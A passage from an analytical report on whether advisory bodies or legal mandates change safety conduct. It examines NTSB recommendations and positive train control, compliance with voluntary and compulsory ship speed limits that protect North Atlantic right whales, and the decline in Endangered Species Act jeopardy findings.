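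| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 38 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 62 |
| All Transportation Department agencies and the Coast Guard, including these three | 36 | 7 | 84% | 197 |
| All other recipients | 77 | 5 | 94% | Not reported |

The rail regulator had a 100% acceptance rate in 2025, while 38 recommendations remained open after replies that the Board considered inadequate. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025), reporting for the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, instead followed recommendations from the year the Board issued them. They found that the rail regulator had fully implemented five of the 81 recommendations it received between 2015 and 2024.

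In 2010 students from 11 universities, working with the Center for Public Integrity, reported that the Board had essentially given up on 1,952 recommendations, about one in six of all it had made since 1967. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Journalism Investigation Targets Adoption of NTSB Recommendations* (2010) summarises their findings. Their figure is consistent with the Board's 82%, though it sounds much worse. If recipients satisfactorily complete 82% of closed recommendations, they fail to do so for the other 18%, which is close to one in six.

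The more troubling finding was that the average time to implement a recommendation had risen from 3.4 to 5.4 years over the previous decade. Ray LaHood, then Secretary of Transportation, answered that his department had already completed more recommendations in 2010 than in any of the previous five years.

Roggow's study shows both refusal and delay more clearly because it follows a fixed group of recommendations, all 187 that the Board issued on aviation from 2015 to 2019. Roggow sorted them by the kind of remedy they proposed and used software to rate the tone of the letters between the Board and the recipients. By 31 January 2025 the Board had closed 118 of them. It had accepted the recipient's response in 80 cases, rejected it in 29, and closed the other nine for other reasons. Excluding those nine, the acceptance rate was 73%, lower than the Board's long-run figure for all transport.

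The other 69 were still open at least five years after the Board issued them, so recipients had completed only 43% of the original 187 to the Board's satisfaction. The Board had accepted the recipient's plan in 55 of the open cases. If all of those plans succeed and the other 14 end in refusal, the acceptance rate will reach about 76%.

More than half of the recommendations concerned company practices, management, staffing or regulation, and these were relatively more common among the failures. Roggow suggests that excessive costs or institutional conflicts of interest may have prevented acceptance, but did not test either explanation. Roggow was also the only coder, did not measure how consistent the coding was, and ran no statistical tests on the differences.

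### Regulators and companies

The Board's advice seems to be accepted more often outside the federal government. In 2025 the acceptance rate was 94% among recipients other than the transport agencies and the Coast Guard, compared with 84% among those agencies. But the first group includes states, trade associations and unions as well as companies, and the Board may have asked the two groups for very different things.

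In two of Roggow's recommendations, made after midair collisions, the Board asked the FAA and three companies that provide air traffic control under contract to brief their staff on the controllers' errors and to use the accidents in training. Only the companies satisfied the Board. All four received the same request, so a difference in burden is unlikely to explain the result, though two recommendations are too few to support a general rule.

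Featherston, Sterman and colleagues found in *Up in the Air* that the Board had sent 1,396 of its 1,752 aviation recommendations since 2000 to the FAA. Many of these ask the FAA to impose a requirement on airlines or manufacturers. When the FAA agrees, the Board has persuaded a regulator, which then compels the operators. For example, the Board urged the FAA to prohibit commercial flights with open doors if passengers wore harnesses that they could not quickly release, and the FAA did so three days later. The advice persuaded the FAA, but the case does not show whether the companies would have followed it voluntarily. An acceptance rate made up largely of such cases cannot show that operators change their conduct without a mandate.

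Better evidence comes from the changes operators make during an investigation, before the Board has recommended anything. The Board counted 356 "safety actions" of this general kind in 2025. After a streetcar derailed in Somerville, Massachusetts, investigators could not establish why its driver had passed a double red signal, because the vehicle had no camera recording the cab. They explained the value of cameras to the local transit authority, which began installing them on all its streetcars. After a train hit the buffer at the end of a line in Philadelphia, the city's transit authority worked with investigators, cut the approach speed at end-of-line stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour, and fitted devices that automatically brake a train if it overshoots.

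These operators had just had an accident, so they had strong reasons to act whatever the Board did. The Board's definition of a safety action also includes changes that began independently of its investigation. It would therefore be wrong to credit the Board with all 356 safety actions. In the streetcar case, though, the investigators pointed out a specific gap and the operator filled it.

Public criticism can also influence a company. Norfolk Southern's top executives committed to addressing the Board's recommendations on the 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, two weeks after a hearing at which the Board's chair accused the railroad of interfering with the investigation, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *After scathing NTSB hearing, Norfolk Southern pledges to improve safety*. The timing suggests that *R*, the loss of reputation from refusing, mattered at least as much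 as expertise. However, the executives were promising changes, which is easier than making them.

### Positive train control

The Board's longest campaign was for positive train control, which uses GPS, trackside radio towers and onboard computers to automatically stop a train that passes a red signal or slow one that is going too fast. The industry puts the cost of the national system at about $14 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. finally has a system to prevent deadly rail accidents* (2021).

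The Board first recommended something similar after two passenger trains collided near Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. It asked the Federal Railroad Administration to consider automatic control at places where passenger trains had to meet. The railroads were close to financial collapse and could not have paid for it. By the 1990s their finances were recovering, and several, led by Amtrak and the freight railroad BNSF, ran pilot programmes. Grady Cothen, then a senior safety official at the agency, recalled that the major railroads were willing to experiment but had not committed to installing the system.

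The regulator concluded that it could not order them to, because federal rules required the benefits of a new regulation to outweigh its costs. In the mid-1990s it estimated that automatic control would prevent about seven deaths a year. At the start of 2021 the government valued a life at just under $10 million, which gives a rough annual benefit of

$$7 \times \$10\text{ million} = \$70\text{ million}$$

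At that rate, it would take 200 years for the value of the lives saved to cover a cost of $14 billion. This calculation leaves out injuries, damage and the efficiency gains that railroads later expected, and the industry had reason to estimate its costs on the high side. Even so, it explains why the advice had so little effect. The cost of following it, *C*, was enormous, and the railroads' own gain, *B*, was even smaller than the total benefit because most of that benefit went to passengers and crews.

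Some members of Congress supported requiring positive train control, and after the 2006 elections the House passed a bill to do so. Industry opposition kept it from passing the Senate. On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink driver who was texting ran a red signal at Chatsworth and hit a Union Pacific freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which required the largest freight railroads and regular intercity and commuter passenger services to install train control by the end of 2015 (NTSB's *Implement Positive Train Control in 2015* (2015) sets out the Act's terms).

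The mandate did not work quickly either. Detailed regulations took four years, including a court challenge, and some railroads lobbied for delay. When Sarah Feinberg took over the rail regulator in January 2015, its safety chief told her nobody would meet the deadline. That May, an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. Amtrak had been within weeks of activating the system's equipment on that side of the line. Congress extended the deadline but kept the requirement, and the federal government gave commuter railroads $3.4 billion towards the cost. The railroads finished by 31 December 2020.

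By then the Board had investigated 154 accidents that train control could have prevented. According to the Belfer Center, the accidents killed 305 people and led to 82 recommendations.

These recommendations largely failed as advice to operators. Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads told the Los Angeles Times that the railroads would have built a national system eventually, at their own pace. The pilot programmes and Amtrak's work on train control in the north-east in the early 2000s give his claim some support. But most railroads were not ready seven years after Congress made the system compulsory, so they would probably have taken much longer without a law.

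The recommendations look more useful as preparation for the law. By the time the crash created the political will to act, the Board had advocated train control for decades, railroads had tested it, and the House had passed a bill to require it. Without that work, Congress might have settled for something narrower, such as a ban on drivers using phones. The Board nearly dropped train control from its Most Wanted List in the late 1990s because the prospects seemed so poor, but Robert Lauby, one of its officials, argued successfully for keeping it.

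It is still hard to say how much difference the Board made. Cothen said officials had expected railroads to install the system only after a very serious accident in a major metropolitan area, and Rush said the proposals for a law were going nowhere before Chatsworth. Congress probably would not have acted without the crash, and the Board's recommendations probably affected how it responded.

In its statistics, the NTSB counts compliance required by law as a success for its advice. In January 2021 it announced that it would close recommendations to CSX, Canadian National and the Chicago commuter railroad Metra as "acceptable action" because the railroads had met the legal deadline (NTSB, 2021). The recommendation to CSX followed a 1996 collision that killed 11 people. CSX took nearly 25 years to comply and was under a statutory mandate for half of that time, but its compliance raises the acceptance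 rate as much as a manufacturer's voluntary correction of a manual does.

### Candour and cost

The Board's defenders regard its lack of power as a strength. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can’t require them* recounts that when Congress separated the Board from the regulators, it wanted a body whose conclusions "may be critical" of them. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the Board blamed Boeing's inadequate training and oversight of its factory workers. It also named the FAA's ineffective enforcement as a contributing cause, a conclusion the FAA would have found much harder to reach about itself.

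Technical skill adds to the Board's authority. In 2025 its laboratories completed work on 529 recorders and other electronic devices and carried out 210 examinations of materials. An operator may not be able to discover on its own why a part failed, so the Board's explanation can raise *B* by revealing a danger the operator did not know about.

The claim that witnesses speak more openly to investigators who can't punish them is plausible but harder to establish. A company that admits a mistake to the Board may still face a regulator's fine or a lawsuit, so it still has some reason to hide the mistake. The accusation against Norfolk Southern suggests that a company may obstruct even an investigator who cannot fine it. The Board also has a role in punishment, since it hears appeals from pilots and mechanics whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked. A fair test, which the acceptance rate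 does not provide, would compare what witnesses tell the Board with what witnesses to similar accidents tell investigators who can penalise them.

The Board's independence also has a drawback. It leaves cost-benefit analysis to recipients because, according to GAO, it believes that they are best placed to judge the value of reducing a risk. The FAA, however, must weigh costs against benefits before it issues a major rule. Featherston and colleagues examined the letters about recommendations to which the FAA had given an unacceptable response, and found the word "cost" in 90 files and references to cost-benefit analysis in at least 29. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told them that the Board was "not under those restraints". Some refusals may therefore be reasonable, and a higher acceptance rate would not always be better for the public.

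The critics' account fits train control well, but not every refusal. In 2025 the Board closed seven recommendations to transport agencies and the Coast Guard as unacceptable. In three of them, it had asked the FAA only to issue a notice or revise guidance for its own inspectors. One was to remind inspectors of the risks when an airline goes through a merger, bankruptcy or high staff turnover. The FAA replied that it had already told staff about the accident in question through a daily bulletin, and considered the matter closed. The reminder would have cost very little, and the FAA seems to have refused because it thought it had done enough, which neither the expertise view nor the cost view predicts.

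A midair collision near Washington in January 2025 has since tested the Board's influence over both easy and burdensome changes. An Army helicopter hit a passenger jet approaching Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. In March the Board issued urgent recommendations about helicopter traffic, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. AIN (2026) reported that by May 2026 the FAA had restricted helicopters in the area, closed some routes and reduced the number of arrivals at the airport. Some of these changes, such as the cut in arrivals, were a substantial burden. The FAA directs this traffic itself, so it was the operator in this case and needed no new law to change its conduct.

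The Board's final report, in January 2026, made 50 recommendations. In one, the Board asked the FAA to require a collision-warning technology called ADS-B In, which would have given both crews more time and helped them locate each other. In a February letter to House committee leaders, the NTSB (2026) warned that the ALERT Act, as then drafted, would not implement that recommendation or many others. The House passed the Act in April, but the Senate had already passed a different bill, and by July Congress had not reconciled the two, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*. That month the NTSB complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the safety gaps behind the collision.

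## The view that costly conduct changes only under a mandate: ship speeds and right whales

Railroads installed train control only after Congress required it, but nobody can observe what they would have done without the law. Ships on the US East Coast allow a closer comparison because, since 2008, largely the same fleet has faced 10-knot speed limits (about 11.5 miles per hour) that are mandatory in some places and voluntary in others. Both kinds of limit protect the North Atlantic right whale, of which about 382 remained in 2025, according to Global News' *Strong calving season provides glimmer of hope for endangered right whales*. If costly conduct changes only under a mandate, crews should slow down where the law requires it, keep their normal speed where NOAA Fisheries only asks them to slow down, and comply with requests that cost them little.

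### Compulsory and voluntary slow zones

NOAA Fisheries' *Reducing Vessel Strikes to North Atlantic Right Whales* sets out the ten seasonal management areas where the compulsory limits apply. Their boundaries and dates are the same every year. From November to April, for instance, ships must slow down within 20 nautical miles of New York harbour, Delaware Bay and Chesapeake Bay. The limit off Georgia and northern Florida, where the whales give birth, applies from 15 November to 15 April. Areas off Massachusetts have limits at various times between January and July.

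When whales are detected elsewhere, the voluntary requests apply in dynamic management areas, or slow zones. Each request lasts 15 days, and NOAA Fisheries extends it if the whales stay. *Go Slow, Whales Below*, a study by Singer, Mustain and colleagues (2023) for the campaign group Oceana, explains that each area is a rectangle reaching 15 nautical miles beyond the place where the whales were.

Researchers can tell which ships slow down because ships broadcast their speed. *Compliance with vessel speed restrictions to protect North Atlantic right whales* (Silber et al., 2014) describes how each ship's transponder transmits its identity, position, heading and satellite-measured speed by radio several times a minute. International rules require transponders on ships of 300 gross tons or more, and the US Coast Guard requires them on nearly all vessels in US waters. Receivers along the coast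 collect hundreds of these signals from a single trip. The data therefore cover nearly all the regulated ships, whereas most studies of compliance rely on occasional inspections or companies' own reports.

### Slowing down and changing course

The case for mandates began with Lagueux and colleagues' finding that compliance was 16% with recommended speeds and 75% with compulsory ones. They also found that ships averaged 14.5 knots under the recommendation and 10.5 knots under the rule. Compliance with the recommended routes in the same waters was 43% before the agency began work on the routes, then rose to 52%, 84% and 96% in the following years.

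A rough calculation suggests why captains treated the two requests so differently. A ship that normally travels at *v* knots and slows to 10 knots over *D* nautical miles loses

$$t = D\left(\frac{1}{10} - \frac{1}{v}\right)\ \text{hours}$$

A ship that slows from 14.5 knots to 10 loses 37 minutes over 20 miles. A detour at 14.5 knots would have to add nine miles to take as much time. Lagueux and colleagues did not report how much distance the recommended routes added, but a ship entering the same port by a different lane probably sails much less than nine extra miles.

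The difference in cost explains why captains followed the routes while most ignored the speed advice better than the expectation of regulation does. Captains may have expected regulation, since NOAA Fisheries took comments on a proposed speed rule in 2006, in the middle of the study period, but that prospect applied at least as much to the speed advice as to the routes. However, a route is also easier to follow because the navigator can plot it once, before departure.

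The cheap request may also have done more for the whales. Lagueux and colleagues estimated that slower speeds and recommended routes together cut the probability of a ship killing a right whale by 71.9%. For the speed limit alone, their estimate was 38.5%, according to Silber and Bettridge (2012), in *An Assessment of the Final Rule to Implement Vessel Speed Restrictions*. If the two effects multiply, the routes account for a reduction of

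$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.719}{1 - 0.385} \approx 54\%$$

So even if operators follow only cheap advice, a regulator can achieve a lot by finding cheap things to recommend.

### Asking ships to slow down where whales have just appeared

The expertise view should hold best in dynamic areas, because experts are telling captains that endangered whales are there now. *Vessel Operator Response to a Voluntary Measure for Reducing Collisions with Whales* covers 3,324 trips through these areas by 1,100 vessels, most of them international merchant ships. Cargo, tanker and passenger ships all averaged more than 10 knots inside the areas, barely slower than outside. NOAA Fisheries' *North Atlantic Right Whale (Eubalaena glacialis) Vessel Speed Rule Assessment* (2020) likewise found that cooperation in dynamic areas fell well short of compliance in the seasonal areas.

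Few ships went around the dynamic areas either, which the cost view does not easily explain. Suppose a ship travelling at 14.5 knots is heading for the middle of an area 30 miles square, and its captain learns of the area 50 miles before reaching it. Slowing down to cross the area would add 56 minutes. Steering for the corner and rejoining the original course 50 miles beyond the area would add about four miles, or 18 minutes. If cost alone decided, more captains would presumably have taken the detour, as they took the recommended routes off Florida and Georgia.

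Poor notice is a likely reason that ships didn't heed the dynamic areas. A recommended route is on the chart every year, while a dynamic area may appear when a ship is already at sea. The Marine Mammal Commission reports that some survey teams pass on sightings within two hours and others wait until the end of the day. Mariners at a 2024 workshop asked to receive the areas as shapes they could use immediately on their navigation displays, instead of lists of coordinates. Shipping representatives there also wanted seasonal measures that they could plan voyages around. Some of the difference in compliance between seasonal and dynamic areas is therefore due to predictability rather than legal force.

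This objection applies less to the comparison by Lagueux and colleagues, because the speed advice and the speed rule covered the same calving ground. However, their study compares different years, a weakness that the comparison of seasonal and dynamic areas avoids. Because the two comparisons have different flaws but similar results, legal force very likely made a difference.

Canada has tried a voluntary limit with much better notice. Since 2020 its transport department has asked ships to keep to 10 knots in the Cabot Strait, between Newfoundland and Nova Scotia, during set periods each spring and autumn. In *Cabot Strait*, a report for Oceana Canada, Vatcher and Elmslie (2025) tracked 8,259 trips through the strait up to 2024 and found that ships complied on 43% of them. The rate was 43% in the first year and 42% in the last, so compliance did not improve despite five years of repeated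 requests and growing evidence of the danger to whales.

Vatcher and Elmslie conclude that voluntary measures don't work, but their figures suggest that these had some effect. In the two weeks before and after each slowdown, only 14% of trips stayed under 10 knots. The request therefore seems to have brought about 29% of trips under that speed, too many to be consistent with the claim that costly conduct changes only under a mandate. However, slowing down may have been a fairly small burden there. Most ships in the strait travelled at between 10 and 14 knots, and a ship that normally goes at 12 knots loses only 20 minutes over 20 miles by slowing to 10.

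### Enforcing the compulsory limit

Ships rarely complied fully with the compulsory limit at first. Silber and colleagues analysed 201,862 trips by 8,009 vessels from November 2008 to August 2013. In the first season, ships stayed at or below 10 knots for the whole distance on only 4.0% of trips through the seasonal areas, even though the agencies had publicised the rule through almost every available means of reaching mariners. By the fifth season the figure was still only 23.7%.

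The same ships did slow down, though often not to 10 knots. In the first season, they travelled above 10 knots for 57% of their distance in the seasonal areas while the limit applied, compared with 83% in the months when it did not. By the fifth season, the figures were 27% and 80%, so a general trend towards slower shipping explains very little of the improvement. Crews who cared only about whales would also speed up once the whales had left, so the seasonal difference alone doesn't prove that the law was responsible. But ships barely slowed in the dynamic areas, where whales were present and no law applied.

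Silber and colleagues compared ships' behaviour before and after each of four enforcement programmes that ran during these years. Coast Guard crews radioed speeding ships and asked them to slow down. NOAA's law enforcement office wrote to companies about particular violations. NOAA Fisheries sent members of two trade associations, the World Shipping Council and the Chamber of Shipping of America, monthly reports on every trip. NOAA's lawyers fined a few of the worst offenders.

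| Group of ships | Trips entirely within the limit, before | After | Distance above 10 knots, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a radio call | 4.9% | 11.8% | 70.3% | 48.7% |
| Received a letter | 2.6% | 14.3% | 66.3% | 33.3% |
| Monthly reports, World Shipping Council | 3.3% | 29.0% | 51.7% | 20.8% |
| Monthly reports, Chamber of Shipping of America | 29.5% | 55.6% | 35.8% | 12.3% |
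| Received a fine | 3.3% | 40.4% | 62.0% | 14.5% |
| All ships, first season and fifth season | 4.0% | 23.7% | 57.3% | 26.9% |

The last row, for all ships, matters because the whole fleet was slowing down. The share of distance travelled above the limit fell by 33 percentage points among ships whose companies received letters, only slightly more than the 30 points for all ships. It fell by 48 points after a fine, but this may overstate the effect of fines, because officials fined ships with unusually bad records, which would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Only 14 of the 28 fined vessels appear in the later records.

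The Chamber of Shipping's members kept to the limit on 29.5% of trips before they received any reports, nine times the rate for the World Shipping Council's members. Silber and colleagues attribute this partly to the Chamber's many tankers, which normally travel at 10 to 15 knots and so lose little time by complying. Cargo ships normally travel at 15 to 25 knots and lose between 40 and 72 minutes over 20 miles, yet they changed more than tankers did over the five seasons. The time lost by complying seems to predict which ships comply without pressure, but not which ships respond to it. Officials also named cargo ships in enforcement actions more often than any other type.

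Compliance across the fleet improved sharply in the third season, which began in November 2010. The first fines came that month and the monthly reports started in December, so the timing doesn't distinguish the effect of the fines from that of the reports. But the trade associations asked for regular reports shortly after the fines, which suggests that the fines made the information more valuable to them.

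The fines were tiny compared with the cost of slowing down. The lawyers issued 28 notices of violation, with an average penalty of $21,845. Over the five seasons ships broke the limit on roughly 79,000 trips, so the average fine per offending trip was

$$\frac{28 \times \$21{,}845}{79{,}000} \approx \$8$$

NOAA Fisheries' 2020 assessment estimated that the rule cost industry $28.3 million to $39.4 million a year. That is about $1,600 to $2,200 for each of the roughly 18,000 trips in the fifth season. The figures come from different years, but no plausible correction would close the large gap between this cost and the expected fine. A company that knew the true odds of being fined and weighed only fines against lost time would have kept speeding.

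Companies may have overestimated the risk of a fine because the trade press reported the fines and the agency's press releases named the companies fined. A fine also reached head office, which could order the whole fleet to slow down, whereas perhaps only the captain knew about a radio call. Some companies may have a policy of obeying the law once reminded that they are breaking it. On the yardstick for the operator's choice, a mandate can therefore add much more than the expected penalty *pL*. It can also raise *R*, because a company that breaks the law looks worse than one that declines a request.

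Slowing down also cost less than the agency had predicted. In 2008 it projected an economic impact of $137.3 million, which Silber and Bettridge revised to at most $52.4 million or $79.0 million, depending on the price of fuel. These totals include indirect effects, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 2020 figure. Still, operators who shared the agency's original expectation would have overestimated *C* when they ignored the voluntary limit, and the mandate forced them to learn the actual cost.

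### How the choice of measure changes the result

Lagueux and colleagues found 75% compliance in the rule's first winter, while Silber and colleagues found 4.0% in a season that included the same months. Silber and colleagues counted a trip as compliant only if every signal showed a speed of 10 knots or less. The 75% figure covers only the waters off Florida and Georgia, but geography is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

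A ship that crosses a 20-mile area at 7 knots for the first half and 14 knots for the second averages 9.3 knots. If researchers use average speed, it complies with a 10-knot limit, even though it was too fast for half the distance. If they count any moment above 10 knots, it has broken the limit. A second ship that holds 9.9 knots but touches 10.1 for a minute also fails the any-moment test, though it is far less dangerous to whales than the first.

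Using the any-moment test for trips between November 2020 and July 2022, Singer and colleagues found that 84% of vessels exceeded 10 knots in the compulsory areas and 82% in the voluntary ones. By this measure, the mandate had no effect. NOAA Fisheries, by contrast, had put compliance in the compulsory areas at 81% in 2018–19, and its *North Atlantic Right Whale Speed Zone Dashboard* (2026) still describes compliance as high overall.

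The any-moment test matches the rule, which sets a maximum speed rather than an average. But it counts some lawful trips as violations, because captains may go faster when wind, currents or sea conditions severely restrict a ship's ability to manoeuvre. They must record the reason in the logbook, but according to the Marine Mammal Commission nobody collects the logbooks. The test is also harder to pass in a larger area. If a ship had a 5% chance of drifting above the limit in any mile, it would fail on 64% of 20-mile crossings and 87% of 40-mile crossings.

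Distance travelled above the limit is a better guide to the danger than whether a ship broke the limit at any point on a trip. In the fifth season studied by Silber and colleagues, ships broke the limit at some point on 76% of trips but kept within it for 73% of the distance. When they exceeded it, they averaged 11.7 knots, compared with 14.1 when no limit applied. Counting only the trips with a violation misses this partial slowing, which was most of what the rule had achieved.

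Even the any-moment test doesn't always support the sceptics' view. Vatcher and Elmslie cite an earlier Oceana analysis in which 41% of vessels exceeded 10 knots in a voluntary area south of Nantucket, but only 12% did so in a compulsory area off nearby Block Island. They applied essentially the same test to the voluntary slowdown in the Cabot Strait and found 43% compliance, well above the 23.7% that Silber and colleagues found under the American mandate. However, the Canadian figure leaves out days when bad weather suspended the slowdown, and ships there didn't have to slow down as much to comply. Comparing compliance rates across different waters can therefore make a request look more effective than a law. The change from each area's normal speeds is a fairer test.

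### Paying ships to slow down

From May to December, the authorities ask ships of 300 gross tons or more to keep to 10 knots in several areas off the US West Coast, where blue, fin and humpback whales feed. Vatcher and Elmslie cite an early study, published in 2012 by McKenna and colleagues, in which no vessel kept to the recommended speed in a Californian slow zone.

A programme called Protecting Blue Whales and Blue Skies now offers shipping companies money and public recognition for slowing down. According to the Marine Mammal Commission, participating ships achieved 85% cooperation in 2025, and the programme estimates that this made them 40% less dangerous to whales than in 2016. Joining is voluntary, and companies that find slowing down easiest have the most reason to join, so the rate for all ships is probably lower. Even so, these ships slowed down without a mandate, although it made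 their voyages take longer.

This result counts against the claim that only a mandate changes costly conduct, but it supports the broader idea that cost determines whether operators change their conduct. The payments offset *C*, and the recognition gives companies a reputation they would lose by speeding. NOAA Fisheries offers no such reward in its dynamic areas on the East Coast.

Recognition can also support a mandate. Managers of the Stellwagen Bank marine sanctuary, off Massachusetts, send captains and companies report cards on their compliance with the compulsory speed limits. In 2025 about 91% of vessels received an A or A+, and failing grades went mainly to vessels on their first visit. The remaining speeding is probably due more to ignorance of the rule than to a decision to break it.

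### The 2022 proposal and the present rule

NOAA Fisheries' *Amendments to the North Atlantic Right Whale Vessel Strike Reduction Rule*, proposed in August 2022, would have made the speed limits in dynamic areas compulsory, redrawn the seasonal areas, and extended the rule to most vessels between 35 and 65 feet long. Had the agency adopted the proposal, researchers could have compared the same type of unpredictable area before and after the limits became compulsory, which would have separated the effect of legal force from the effect of notice.

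Ports, shipping companies, pilots and recreational boaters objected to the proposed speed limits. The American Pilots' Association argued that slower ships would be harder to handle in narrow channels and that the limits would endanger pilot boat crews (Marine Technology News, *American Pilots’ Association Supports NOAA's Move to Adapt North Atlantic Right Whale*, 2026). The proposal drew about 90,000 public comments. *NOAA withdraws North Atlantic right whale proposal* (Cusick, 2025) reports that the proposal then spent 11 months at the White House without a decision. NOAA Fisheries withdrew it in January 2025, days before the change of administration, and said it lacked the time to finish, according to CBS News.

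In its March 2026 *Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, NOAA Fisheries asked for evidence on replacing the seasonal areas with dynamic ones and with technology that helps ships avoid whales. It left open whether the new dynamic areas would be compulsory. The record of the existing dynamic areas suggests that most large ships would return to their normal speeds if the new ones were voluntary. The Marine Mammal Commission advised the agency to keep the 2008 rule until an alternative has proved more protective. It cited a technical review that found no detection system ready for routine use by individual ships.

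On 17 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the agency to use avoidance technology as it modernises the rule. The order does not repeal or suspend the speed limit, according to Trade Only Today's *Vessel Speed Rule Addressed in Executive Order* (2026). Viking Yachts, a boatbuilder that has campaigned for changes, said it expected a formal proposal by December. In November, NOAA Fisheries' website still listed only the advance notice, and the seasonal limits around New York and the other mid-Atlantic ports took effect as usual.

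## Whether regulators make fewer adverse findings when the findings carry consequences

NOAA Fisheries proposed making its voluntary slow zones for right whales compulsory, which would have made them harder to ignore. Legal force also made the zones harder to adopt, and the agency eventually withdrew the plan after strong opposition.

A regulator that knows its finding will stop or alter a project may hesitate to make it. Operators could then obey every finding while many dangerous projects went ahead without an adverse one. Jeopardy opinions are the best test of this, because researchers have counted them in several periods since 1979. Such opinions have become extremely rare, and people disagree about why.

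### The counts from 1979 to 2017

*Data contradict common perceptions about a controversial provision of the US Endangered Species Act* (Malcom and Li, 2015) analysed every consultation that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded from January 2008 to April 2015. Malcom and Li both worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group. Its president, Clark (2016), compared their result with two earlier counts. *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection* (Evans, Malcom and Li, 2019) later did the same analysis for NOAA Fisheries' consultations.

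| Agency and period | Consultations | Jeopardy findings | Share of all consultations | Share of formal consultations | Projects cancelled, blocked or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 1979–81 | 10,762 | 173 | 1.6% | Not reported | 2 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 1987–91 | 73,560 | 350 | 0.48% | About 18% | 18 |
| Fish and Wildlife Service, 2008–15 | 88,290 | 2 | 0.002% | 0.03% | 0 |
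| NOAA Fisheries, 2000–17 | 24,893 | 72 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0 |

The Fish and Wildlife Service found jeopardy twice between 2008 and 2015. At the 1979–81 rate, it would have done so about 1,400 times. The two findings concerned the Forest Service's use of fire retardant and a water project in California's Central Valley that threatened the delta smelt, a small fish. Both projects went ahead with changes.

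The decline is smaller than it looks. Between the first two periods, the number of findings rose from about 58 to 70 a year. The rate fell because agencies consulted about four times as often, presumably over many more harmless projects. Li (2017) adds in *Testimony of Ya-Wei Li*, a statement to a House subcommittee, that two consultations produced 63% of the 350 findings in 1987–91. If each of those two counts once, about 132 findings remain, or 0.18% of consultations. At that rate the Service would have made nearly 160 jeopardy findings in 2008–15, still about 80 times the actual number.

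The count of two may also be too low. *Critical Habitat and the Challenge of Regulating Small Harms* (Owen 2012) examined 4,048 opinions about protected fish from 2005 to 2009, counting each species separately. The Fish and Wildlife Service found jeopardy in 7.2% of its opinions and NOAA Fisheries in 0.54%. Without one Utah field office, the Service's figure falls to 2.4%. Owen's percentages imply that this office made about 59 of the Service's 78 jeopardy findings and found jeopardy in roughly one in five of its opinions.

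The Utah office kept finding jeopardy unusually often until November 2008, eleven months into Malcom and Li's period, yet neither of the two jeopardy findings they counted came from a Utah project, so the Service's database probably missed some of Utah's. Even if all 59 were made in 2008, the rate for 2008–15 would be only 0.07%, less than half the adjusted rate for 1987–91.

The figures for cancelled projects include only those that ended because of a jeopardy finding, so they leave out any that an agency abandoned during informal talks.

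### Changing a project before the finding

An agency that expects a jeopardy opinion can change its project before the opinion is issued. The wildlife agency then finds no jeopardy, so a count of jeopardy findings does not include a change that the law caused. Owen considers such revisions the main reason that jeopardy findings are rare, but leaves open whether the acting agency or the wildlife agency usually gives way.

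There is good evidence that acting agencies sometimes change their projects to avoid an adverse finding. One NOAA Fisheries biologist told Owen that the wildlife agencies occasionally send out a draft jeopardy opinion, and that the acting agency usually responds by changing the project. Others said they routinely ask for changes to a project's description, requests that don't appear in the published opinion. According to *A Wider View of the Impacts of Critical Habitat Designation*, a reply to Owen, private landowners and developers also often take expensive steps early to avoid the greater expense of formal consultation.

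Li describes a plan that the Army Corps of Engineers drew up in 2013 to reduce the harm that its flood control and navigation work on the lower Mississippi did to three protected species. The plan did not commit the Corps to any of its measures. Five months later, during consultation on the same work, the Corps promised to carry them out, and the Fish and Wildlife Service quickly concluded that the work would not jeopardize the species.

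Early changes can prevent a jeopardy finding only if someone recognises the risk in time. Evans and colleagues compared acting agencies' expectations with NOAA Fisheries' conclusions and found that they agreed 79% of the time. In 71% of the disagreements, the acting agency had underestimated the harm. In 22 consultations, almost a third of those with a jeopardy finding, the acting agency had expected no significant harm to a species that NOAA Fisheries concluded the project would jeopardise.

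In the same study's table of judgements about individual species, acting agencies overestimated harm about 11,100 times and underestimated it about 3,500 times. Most of the overestimates were mild, and one consultation can cover many species, which may explain why the two sets of figures show opposite patterns. Evans and colleagues assumed that NOAA Fisheries was right whenever it disagreed with an acting agency, because they had no data on what later happened to the animals.

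If surprises like these 22 had been as common in the Fish and Wildlife Service's consultations, the Service would have made about 78 jeopardy findings in 2008–15, even if every agency that foresaw a danger had removed it. The comparison is rough because marine species differ from those on land, but it suggests that better planning by acting agencies cannot be the whole explanation.

The share of consultations that became formal rose from about 2.7% in 1987–91 to 7.7% in 2008–15. This is further evidence against the idea that agencies learned to remove dangers during informal talks, because fewer projects should then have needed a formal opinion. Agencies may have made more of their changes during formal consultation, or more projects may have needed formal consultation because the list of protected species grew.

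Li accepts that agencies plan better than they used to, but doubts that this accounts for every consultation, because some involved highly controversial projects whose sponsors cared mainly about getting them built.

### Avoiding the conflict that a finding brings

The alternative is that the wildlife agencies hold back. Suppose a regulator believes there is a probability *j* that a project would jeopardise a species. A correct finding that the operator obeys would prevent harm *H*, and the operator will obey with probability *g*. Making the finding costs the regulator *F* in lawsuits, political attacks and lost budget. It is worth making when

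$$j > \frac{F}{gH}$$

Suppose *H* is 100. If the finding is only advice, *g* might be 0.3 and *F* might be 6, so the regulator makes a finding once the probability of jeopardy exceeds 20%. Legal backing might raise *g* to 0.9. If it also raises *F* to 54, the threshold rises to 60%. If *F* rises only to 9, the threshold falls to 10% and the regulator makes more findings than before. Legal backing therefore discourages findings only when it increases the burden of conflict (*F*) by a larger factor than it increases obedience (*g*).

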